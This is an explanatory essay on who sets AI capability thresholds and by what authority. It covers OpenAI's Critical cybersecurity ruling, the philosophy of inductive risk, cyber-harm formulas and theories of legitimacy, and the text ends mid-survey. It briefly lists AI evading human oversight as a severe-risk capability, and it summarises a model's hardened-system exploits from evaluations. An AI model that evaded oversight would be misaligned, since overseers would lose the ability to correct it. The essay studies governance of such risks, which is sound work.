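# Who Sets AI Capability Thresholds, and by What Authority

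## What is a capability threshold, and what does setting one involve?

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model. When a model reaches that level, the company that built it has to put specified safeguards in place or stop work on it. Thresholds apply to the most capable general-purpose models. The few companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called frontier developers. The thresholds cover abilities that could lead to harm on a very large scale, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems.

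Most thresholds appear in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer states its own thresholds and what it will do when a model crosses one. Capability thresholds are the most common way those frameworks sort risks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers write thresholds down early to constrain later decisions. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that a limit on risk helps to prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, and the same argument applies to limits on capability.

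### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and red lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one capability threshold at the point where a model gives people with only basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The threshold depends on what the model can do, not on how many people would try, how many would succeed or how many would die.

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, they sketch a limit on how much a system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of financial damage.

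A red line marks something that nobody should do, or let an AI system do, whatever safeguards they offer. According to *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, the United States and China have one such understanding, that nuclear weapons stay under human control. A developer that crosses a capability threshold, by contrast, can continue once its safeguards are good enough. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) treats them as related names for a measurable point at which dangerous scenarios become possible.

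(Lawmakers also use compute thresholds, which count the calculations that went into training a model. The EU's AI Act has one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Computation is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.)

Capability thresholds have a practical advantage over risk thresholds because a developer can test what a model does, while estimates of the probability of harm are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company decides how much risk it will accept, models how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and works out the level of ability at which risk would exceed that limit. That level then helps the company set its capability threshold. In 2024 they wrote that companies did not appear to have clear risk limits.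 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk that captures whether harm is possible but often leaves out circumstances beyond the model, such as the current threat from attackers. OpenAI specifies only part of a risk threshold. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but attaches no probability to either figure.

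### The wording of OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI declared for the first time that one of its models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

A model reaches the level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools, can find flaws and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, "without human intervention". (A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.) The second is that the model can devise a new kind of cyberattack and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired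 goal".

The exploit condition covers a fairly narrow ability to find the flaw and write working exploit code. The attack condition requires more invention, since the model has to devise the strategy and execute every stage of it.

Both conditions for Critical concern well-defended targets, which is much of the difference between Critical and High. A model can reach High by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. The exploit condition for Critical also requires that the targets include many critical systems in real use.

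The model must work with almost no human help. A model that needs an expert to pick out the promising leads does not meet the exploit condition, however good its code is. In the attack condition, a person may name the goal, but the model must do everything else.

Setting a threshold also involves deciding what happens when a model reaches it. OpenAI's rule for a model at the Critical level is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. (At the High level, development can continue under appropriate security controls, and safeguards against misuse must be ready before release.) OpenAI therefore sets the condition for ending its own halt. It released GPT-6 Astra, the model it placed at this level, two days after placing it there, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

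OpenAI's threshold does not quantify several of its most important words. It does not specify how many systems count as "many", or how much defence makes a system "hardened". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* offers a standard for risk thresholds that is also useful here: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same answer about the same model. OpenAI's wording would probably not meet it. More exact wording is possible. Magic, a smaller developer, includes in its cyber threshold a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days. But a precise number can still be wrong, and a threshold may need some vagueness to remain useful after the current tests are replaced.

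### Five tasks inside one verb

People say that OpenAI "set" this threshold. Setting a threshold involves five tasks: drafting it, adopting it, measuring a model against it, deciding whether the model has crossed it, and revising it. These tasks require different skills, and different bodies can do them.

Drafting a threshold means choosing its wording. OpenAI's staff develop threat models, which are accounts of how an ability could lead to severe harm, and derive thresholds from them. OpenAI says it takes feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the US government.

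A written threshold takes effect when the company adopts it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. The advisory group only advises, since company leadership appoints its members and can act without it.

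To measure whether a model may have reached a threshold, OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an indicative score chosen in advance. If the advisory group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve human experts or outside evaluators. Outsiders can share the testing while the company keeps all the decisions. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test what Astra could do.

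Ruling on a crossing means deciding whether a particular model has reached the threshold. OpenAI describes this as "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so test scores inform the ruling but don't determine it. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. On 1 September, it ruled in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at that level. In the expert-led tests OpenAI described, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. No test can determine whether results like these amount to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI made that judgment itself.

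Setting a threshold also involves revising it, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI has committed to reviewing its framework at least once a year, and in the 2025 version it removed persuasion from the abilities covered. On 18 August 2026, while the ruling on Astra was still open, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework again. Axios described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said it aimed to extend its safeguards across training and deployment, and it gave no sign of wanting to loosen the Critical level. Still, whoever revises a threshold has some power over every later ruling, because moving the threshold changes which models exceed it.

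The wording of the Critical level does not require that OpenAI perform these tasks. A legislature could adopt the same wording as law, a government testing institute could run the tests, a regulator could rule on the results, and a scientific panel could propose new wording when the old became outdated. Asking governments to test models is therefore a much smaller demand than asking them to rule on the results, though people making either demand might say that developers should not "set their own thresholds".

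### How developers came to hold most of the tasks

AI developers set the first capability thresholds. OpenAI published the original version of its framework in December 2023, and Anthropic issued a policy the same year that matched specific model capabilities to specific safety measures. Governments addressed the subject at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which produced two documents.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records voluntary promises by sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They would define these thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". In the extreme, each company would "commit not to develop or deploy a model or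 system at all" if it could not keep risk below its thresholds. More companies joined later, as the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows.

Under those promises, the company makes most of the decisions. It drafts and adopts the thresholds, assesses whether a model has breached them, and goes ahead if it judges the remaining risk low enough. Governments and other outsiders supply input, but the phrase "as appropriate" leaves the company considerable room to decide how much.

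The other document, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), came from ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia, to identify thresholds" for severe risk, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, used firmer wording, describing this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers gave two examples of abilities that could pose severe risks, which were helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They did not list cyberattack, the ability on which OpenAI made its Critical ruling two years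 later.

The companies have partly kept their promise. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) listed the cyber thresholds of eight signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had not yet set a threshold for it.

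The part about outside input is harder to check, because the companies promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. In 2025, Newman and colleagues complained that Google alone had decided how to determine its cyber threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They were writing an opinion piece in favor of independent oversight, and they do not discuss whom Google may have consulted in private. Any such consultation would still have left the decisions with Google.

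The governments' promise has produced less. The French summit took place in February 2025, and almost a year later Jackson and colleagues wrote that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds of the kind the ministers had described. When OpenAI had to judge Astra in the summer of 2026, it announced a ruling on its own threshold. Separately, the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to define the criteria by which they accept or reject a risk, and some American states have passed laws on developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI now has a separate governance framework for specific regulatory obligations. These measures add outside supervision but leave most of the drafting to developers.

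In late 2026 the tasks fall roughly as follows.

| Possible setter | Tasks it now performs |
|---|---|
| Developers | Draft, adopt, measure, rule and revise, each for its own models |
| Legislatures and regulators | Place duties on developers and supervise them; leave most of the wording of thresholds to them |
| Government testing institutes | Measure, usually by agreement with the developer; their findings do not bind it |
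| Standards bodies | None directly; they write general methods for managing risk |
| Scientific panels | None directly; they collect evidence that drafters can use |
| Independent researchers | Draft proposals that developers are free to ignore |
| The public, and states without a frontier developer | None directly; several such states joined the Seoul ministerial statement |

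## Is a threshold a scientific finding or a value judgment?

A capability threshold is partly a scientific finding and partly a value judgment. This matters for who should set it, because the best-qualified experts would have the strongest claim to set a purely scientific threshold, but their expertise would give them no extra say over a pure value judgment. Evidence bears on what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm, but someone still has to choose how much harm is acceptable and how sure to be before acting. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can keep such choices out of their own work.

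### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments in their work. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely proves one, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

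Rudner found the same judgment in ordinary statistics. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a one-in-twenty risk of seeing an effect where none exists. That figure is a convention and can't be derived from the data.

The claim that a model has reached the Critical level is also a hypothesis. A developer that wrongly rejects it (a miss) may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, while one that wrongly accepts it (a false alarm) delays a useful model or pays for unnecessary protections.

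### The cut-off rule

Suppose an evaluator puts the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at *p*. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and suppose that a correct ruling costs nothing. Declaring the threshold crossed has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the declaration is a mistake only if the model is really below the threshold. Declaring it not crossed has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The evaluator should declare a crossing when the first cost is lower than the second, which happens when

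*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for ruling that a model has crossed the threshold is a probability of 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. Suppose two people read the same test results and agree that the probability is 5%. The one who thinks a miss is 9 times as bad should rule that the model has not crossed, and the one who thinks it is 99 times as bad should rule that it has. Further tests might change the 5%, but they would not show which person has weighed the two errors correctly.

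The rule is a simplification, because a developer can also run more tests or restrict who gets access, and it may be hard to measure a catastrophe and a delayed product on the same scale. But the rule still explains why "probably not" can be a poor reason to approve a model.

Developers have already acted on incomplete evidence. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while saying it lacked "definitive evidence", as Anterola, Ball and colleagues report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Both companies were evidently more worried about missing a dangerous capability than about raising a false alarm. But neither stated how likely it thought the capability was or how harmful each kind of error would be, so outsiders cannot work out what cut-off either company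 used.

### Jeffrey's reply

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly, but both can use the same probability to make their decisions.

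Rudner had anticipated this argument. He held that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% must first accept the hypothesis that it is 5%, and that accepting hypotheses involves values. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that this difficulty, among others, might defeat his own view, but he did not think it saved Rudner's.

Jeffrey's argument is most convincing for general scientific laws, which people use in many different decisions. A ruling on whether a model has crossed a threshold has a much narrower use, because the developer's framework already states what follows from it. Someone has to answer yes or no. Jeffrey gives a good reason to let someone other than the evaluator answer, but whoever does will still need to judge how bad the possible errors would be.

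His proposal also requires evaluators to reach a probability without making value judgments. To do so, they must make many decisions, such as which method to use and how to classify an ambiguous result, and each can make a miss or a false alarm more likely. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that values belong in such decisions, and she calls value-free science "unacceptable science" where research informs public policy. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, separates the claim that scientists should avoid value judgments from the claim that they can, and argues that inductive risk challenges each claim in a different way.

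### Six choices inside a threshold

Even with perfect information about a model, whoever drafts a threshold would have to make choices that are not scientific. At least six such choices appear across the developers' wording that Anterola and colleagues collected and the review of older industries by Koessler and colleagues.

- Which harms count? A threshold can cover deaths and financial losses but omit social disruption, which is harder to measure. Koessler and colleagues sketch a rule that would count the victims of malicious users but not workers who lose their jobs to AI.
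- Harm to whom? American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in schools, hospitals and prisons.
- Compared with what? OpenAI's High level for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A developer that took its rivals' latest models as the baseline would find less added risk. If it also counted the models it expects from rivals, it could excuse its own recklessness by predicting theirs.
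- How much uplift matters? (Uplift is the extra help that a model gives an attacker.) A percentage alone does not answer this, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.
- Who bears the burden of proof? Anthropic's policy asks for "a compelling argument" that a model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophe. A policy that instead asked for proof of danger would let through every model whose results were inconclusive.
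- How much do lost benefits matter? Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefits. Much of the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in anyone's revenue.

### The cyber formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold, or floor, that every developer would share. Current thresholds are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional harm "at severe scale", OpenAI's describe what a model can do, and Anthropic has none. The paper translates all this into expected harm per year:

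expected harm = number of attacks × probability that an attack succeeds × harm per successful attack

The researchers apply the formula to ten types of attack and add up the harm due to AI. For ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies, they start from 50,000 attempts a year and assume that AI adds 10%. They give each of those 5,000 extra attempts a 60% chance of success and put the harm from each success at $4 million, which comes to $12 billion a year. Across all ten types, the total is $67.9 billion for a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026.

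The starting numbers come from dividing up a baseline of $500 billion, an estimate of what cybercrime costs the world each year. The estimate includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property. (Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, which the researchers treat as a lower bound.)

A final step adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Access through a public online service counts as 1. Publishing the model's weights, which lets anyone copy and alter the model, counts as 2. Access limited to vetted customers counts as 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. Vetting lowers the total from $67.9 billion to $0.32 billion, below the $1 billion benchmark that the researchers take from Californian law.

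| Input | Status |
|---|---|
| Global cost of cybercrime, $500 billion | Estimated from victim surveys and security spending; the 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| 60% success rate against large companies | Measured in a simulation: Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs. Its use as a real-world success rate is chosen |
| Division of the baseline among ten types of attack | Chosen to add up to $500 billion |
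| Number of extra attacks due to AI | Chosen |
| Success rates for the other types of attack | Mostly chosen |
| Adjustment for release conditions | Chosen, without a source |
| Benefit of AI to defenders | Set at zero |

The one measured ability makes little difference to the total. A model that failed every run of the simulation would still have a total of $49.9 billion, because most of it comes from phishing and other common crime, where the researchers assumed AI's contribution. The 60% is also doubtful, because when the researchers multiply their estimates for each stage of such an attack, they get 8.4%, and they don't reconcile the two figures.

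Anterola and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and do not base their proposed floor on the dollar figures. The floor's lowest level would apply once a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget. To stop a single lucky run from triggering the rule, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson), one success always puts it there. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has about a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and about a 92% chance in fifty. Whoever picks the number of runs is deciding how often the test may miss a model that can complete the attack, although the choice looks like a detail of test design.

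The choice is more visible in the paper's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by making progress at no less than five times the earlier trend for three months. Mythos Preview came out at about 2.7 times the trend, so it did not cross, but it would have crossed a cut-off of 2.5. The researchers took five from OpenAI's wording because it was the least demanding of the three companies' versions and all of them could accept it. That is a sensible way to get agreement, but it does little to establish how much acceleration would be dangerous.

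### Why the paper has no biological floor

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, but they decline to put numbers into it. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for researchers to observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed, or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these numbers, but they have no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

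The available tests do not fill the gap. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from the initial idea to evading detection. An attacker must get through every stage, so a model that helps greatly with planning may add little danger if making and spreading the agent remain very hard. Most tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge, and models have already reached the maximum score on some. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the full process, but outsiders cannot replicate them. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be noise.

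The researchers also cite a 2024 experiment by RAND, an American research institute, which found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. Rudner's point about significance levels applies here. A significance test limits false alarms, but it can miss a real effect if the study is too small.

Anterola and colleagues write that a future floor would need evidence of uplift at the stages that now hold attackers back. Until someone has that evidence, developers still have to decide whether to release their models. The cut-off rule suggests acting on a small probability if a miss would be catastrophic, but here even experts have no reliable probability to compare with the cut-off.

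### Can a public authority choose the acceptable risk and leave the estimates to experts?

The standard remedy is for experts to estimate the risk and a public authority to decide how much of it is acceptable. The US National Research Council made this distinction influential in 1983, calling the two tasks risk assessment and risk management. Koessler and colleagues reason similarly about AI. They argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits on risk, and better incentives, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. In their view, regulators should ideally set the limits, but companies should do so if regulators do not.

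Limits in other industries show how much an authority has to decide. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A British body treated a probability of one in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss office set that threshold at one in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The Dutch nuclear limit becomes a hundred times stricter when the number of deaths rises tenfold, which reflects a particular aversion to large accidents. Engineers can calculate whether a plant meets such a limit, but they have no special knowledge of how much worse one large accident is than many small ones.

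Values also enter the estimates. An official who learned only that vetted access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause $0.32 billion of harm a year might reasonably approve it. But that figure depends on release adjustments that the researchers chose without a source. If the true adjustments were a little over three times higher, the harm would pass $1 billion. The researchers' assumptions would have largely decided the outcome, even though the official seemed to be choosing the acceptable risk.

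*Toward a More Objective Understanding of the Evidence of Carcinogenic Risk* (Mayo, 1988) describes a similar case at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency's staff had prepared an assessment of formaldehyde when the Reagan administration took office. New officials revised the assessment instead of signing the recommendation based on it. They erased some of the highest risk estimates, played down studies that had found harm in rats and stressed human studies that had found none. Erasing estimates is bad practice. How much weight to give the rat studies is a harder question, because a cautious scientist and a more permissive one could answer it differently in good faith.

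I think the objection shows that experts can't provide a value-free number, but the division of work is still useful. Experts can report a range, show which assumptions change the answer and ask the authority which kind of error it would rather risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, or have separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to bias the overall estimate towards a convenient answer. Rudner likewise thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make.

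In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes that the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which developers have to make choices that depend on value judgments. Developers would record what they decided at each point and why, so that the office could compare the records.

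One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous requests, so it was unclear whether it could have carried them out. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes because it preferred overstating the model's abilities to missing one. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible and notes that OpenAI partly disclosed it, but the company's report did not distinguish it from a technical detail. Her taxonomy would label it as a choice but would not require OpenAI to choose differently, so a regulator that preferred another rule would still need the authority to impose it.

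## What would make the authority to set thresholds legitimate?

Someone has legitimate authority to set a threshold if they have the right to make that decision for other people. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes this normative sense from a sociological one, in which people widely believe that an institution has the right to rule. A developer could therefore persuade most of the public that it should decide how dangerous a model may be without having the right to decide, and a regulator could have that right even if the industry refuses to accept its authority.

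Legitimacy is also different from being right. A legislature, rather than a company, could have the right to set a threshold even if only the company would put it in the correct place. The philosopher John Rawls similarly thought that institutions could be legitimate but unjust, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). People who weigh misses against false alarms differently will want different thresholds, so they can share one only if some of them accept a threshold they wouldn't have chosen.

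A company doesn't need permission to adopt a strict rule for itself. But if a dangerous model would mostly harm outsiders, the company's threshold also determines how much risk they bear, and the company's right to decide that is much less obvious.

### Results, participation and procedure

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from the people governed, who express their will through elections and other forms of participation. Output legitimacy comes from solving those people's problems effectively. A body that sets thresholds would need authority that traces back to the public to have input legitimacy. To have output legitimacy, it would need to set thresholds that prevent serious harm without holding back safe models.

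Output legitimacy is hard to establish for catastrophic risks. A food safety agency can point to falling rates of poisoning, but a year without an AI-enabled pandemic is weak evidence that a biological threshold is in the right place.

Vivien Schmidt (2013) added throughput, her term for what happens between input and output. It covers how open, accountable and inclusive the process is. She argued that a bad process can undermine an institution's legitimacy, but a good one can't make up for poor results or a lack of public participation. So a developer that carefully documents its rulings still has to explain why it has the right to make them.

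### When should a developer defer?

According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, one person normally has authority over another if following the first person's directives would help the second act better on the reasons they already have than relying on their own judgment would.

Suppose a small developer doesn't want its model to help anyone make a biological weapon, but can't run the classified tests that a government institute can. If the developer would avoid that outcome more reliably by following the institute's rulings, the institute has authority over it on this question. The developer should then replace its own assessment with the institute's ruling, rather than weigh the two against each other.

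OpenAI is a harder case, because it probably knows more about its own models than any outsider. But a company with a lot of money at stake may read ambiguous results too favourably. If so, OpenAI could do better by deferring to a body that knows somewhat less but gains nothing from a release.

Viehoff points out in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's directives are little help if people find it as hard to tell what the directives require as to judge the matter themselves. OpenAI's Critical level has this problem because its wording is so vague that another developer adopting it would still have to do much of the judging. Viehoff also argues that different citizens may have reason to follow different experts, in which case no expert has authority over everyone.

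Raz's account explains why a developer should obey a threshold. It is less useful to people a released model might harm, because a threshold doesn't direct them to do anything.

### Institutions that people cannot vote out

Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. They thought global democracy was out of reach for the foreseeable future. They also thought the consent of governments wasn't enough to make these bodies legitimate, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states often can't realistically refuse.

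Buchanan and Keohane instead propose several conditions for legitimacy. Democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. It should not persist in violating basic human rights, it should provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and it should act in line with its stated procedures and goals. It should also give outsiders enough information to check these things and to challenge its goals. An institution's claim to legitimacy gets stronger as it meets more of the conditions about rights, benefits and conduct, and meets them more fully, but none of these three is a strict requirement.

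Under the condition about benefits, a threshold-setter's claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better, even if the setter's own work is no worse than before. When developers published their first frameworks in 2023, they could plausibly argue that nobody else was ready to do the job. That argument is weaker now that government institutes test models, though it may still hold for parts of the job.

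Buchanan and Keohane also explain why even extensive accountability can be inadequate. Accountability requires a standard, information about whether the institution meets it, and someone who can penalize the institution if it doesn't. The World Bank had all three, but it was accountable to its biggest donors. A chief executive who answers to a company's board is in a similar position, because the board doesn't represent everyone at risk from the company's models. Outsiders therefore need to be able to dispute whom an institution answers to, as well as what it decides.

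Outsiders will often struggle to find out whether an institution is doing its job. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably suspect that something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic examine the car. An institution that persistently withholds the information outsiders need should likewise lose the presumption that it is legitimate.

### Fair procedures for refusing treatment

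In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), Norman Daniels and James Sabin studied American health insurers, a closer parallel to AI developers. The insurers, many of them private companies, were deciding which treatments to pay for. Patients and doctors disagreed about the right limits, so the paper proposed four conditions for setting them fairly.

The insurer must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. Those reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs within limited resources. People must be able to appeal, and the insurer must be able to revise a decision in light of new evidence. Someone must enforce the other three conditions, through regulation or otherwise.

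A relevant reason for a threshold might be that a model removes the main obstacle to making a pathogen. A competitor's plan to release a model next month would not qualify unless the developer could explain how its own release would make people safer.

Appeals are harder to transfer from health insurance to AI thresholds. A patient knows that the insurer has refused treatment and has a strong motive to object. When a developer rules that its model is below the threshold, the future victims of a cyberattack don't know that they will be victims. If only the developer can appeal, the procedure will correct false alarms much more often than misses.

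### The case for rule by experts

One argument for letting a small group of people set thresholds is that some threshold decisions are better than others and that group can best identify them. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the general argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know. The argument is that political questions have true answers, only a few people know them, and those people should rule.

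The argument for undemocratic decisions is strongest in an emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a debate about whether such decisions could be legitimate when threats to life are enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and democracy is failing to act. Advanced AI may pose such threats, and some people would say democracy is failing to act on them. But the evidence about what to do is not robust. For example, Anterola and colleagues could not put numbers into their formula for biological weapons.

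The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but he denies that this gives them a right to command. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He argues that other citizens could reasonably doubt the supposed experts, so claiming to know best doesn't justify the experts' authority to everyone subject to it. A citizen might accept that OpenAI's staff understand Astra better than anyone and still doubt that people paid by OpenAI should decide how much danger is acceptable.

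Bryan Caplan, an economist who wanted economists to have more influence over policy, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's requirement of general acceptability came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund wrote in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that the question can sometimes have a satisfactory answer, so he doesn't rule out bosses altogether.

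Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, argues that ignorance or incompetence can disqualify people from exercising power over others. This doesn't require him to claim that experts have earned that power. His argument is a serious challenge to a legislature that doesn't understand the models it regulates. But disqualifying the legislature doesn't establish who should replace it, and a developer whose commercial interests distort its judgment might fail the same standard.

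Raz replies that objections like Estlund's show only that knowledge isn't sufficient for political authority. It could still be necessary. That seems the more useful conclusion for thresholds. Someone who can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one has a poor claim to set them, but the ability to tell doesn't establish that claim on its own.

### Six tests for a threshold-setter

These accounts disagree about where legitimacy comes from, but together they suggest six tests for any proposed setter:

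- Competence: can it work out which abilities would lead to serious harm, and whether a model has them?
- Independence: can it reach an unwelcome answer without losing money, staff or political support?
- Mandate: did someone entitled to give it the job do so, and can they take it back?
- Public reasons: does it explain its decisions in terms that people who disagree could accept as relevant?
- Room to contest and revise: can outsiders challenge a threshold or a ruling, and can the setter change it when the evidence changes?
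- A voice for those at risk: can people who would suffer the harm influence how much risk it accepts?

A threshold setter can do well on some tests of legitimacy and badly on others, and how much each test matters depends on the task. Anyone who adopts a threshold that binds other people needs a popular mandate. A laboratory that only measures a model's abilities hardly needs one, but it does need competence and independence.

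### Where the tests conflict

Competence often conflicts with independence, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. A body that sets thresholds loses their knowledge if it excludes them, but it may come to see the risks as the companies do if it relies on them.

A mandate can also threaten independence. If elected politicians can dismiss a threshold setter, the public has some control over it, but the politicians can also press it to approve a model they want for economic or military reasons. Longer terms of office would reduce that pressure but make a bad setter harder to remove.

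Consultation takes time. OpenAI ruled on Astra 25 days after first announcing that the model might be at the Critical level. A panel that had to hear from every affected group before each ruling might take much longer, while a dangerous model remained in use inside the company. That is a good reason to consult them when drafting the threshold, before any model needs a ruling.

Publishing the reasons for a threshold can conflict with safety, since a full explanation of a biological threshold might help an attacker. Making thresholds easy to revise also makes them easier to weaken. Developers gain most from weakening a threshold when a model is about to cross it, so whoever sets the threshold might allow challenges at any time but not relax it until a challenge has been decided.

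### What 166 experts thought

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Invitations went to 268 members of a network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and to 111 AI researchers outside that network. Of these 379 people, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Each statement about who should set thresholds received 126 to 128 responses.

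| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

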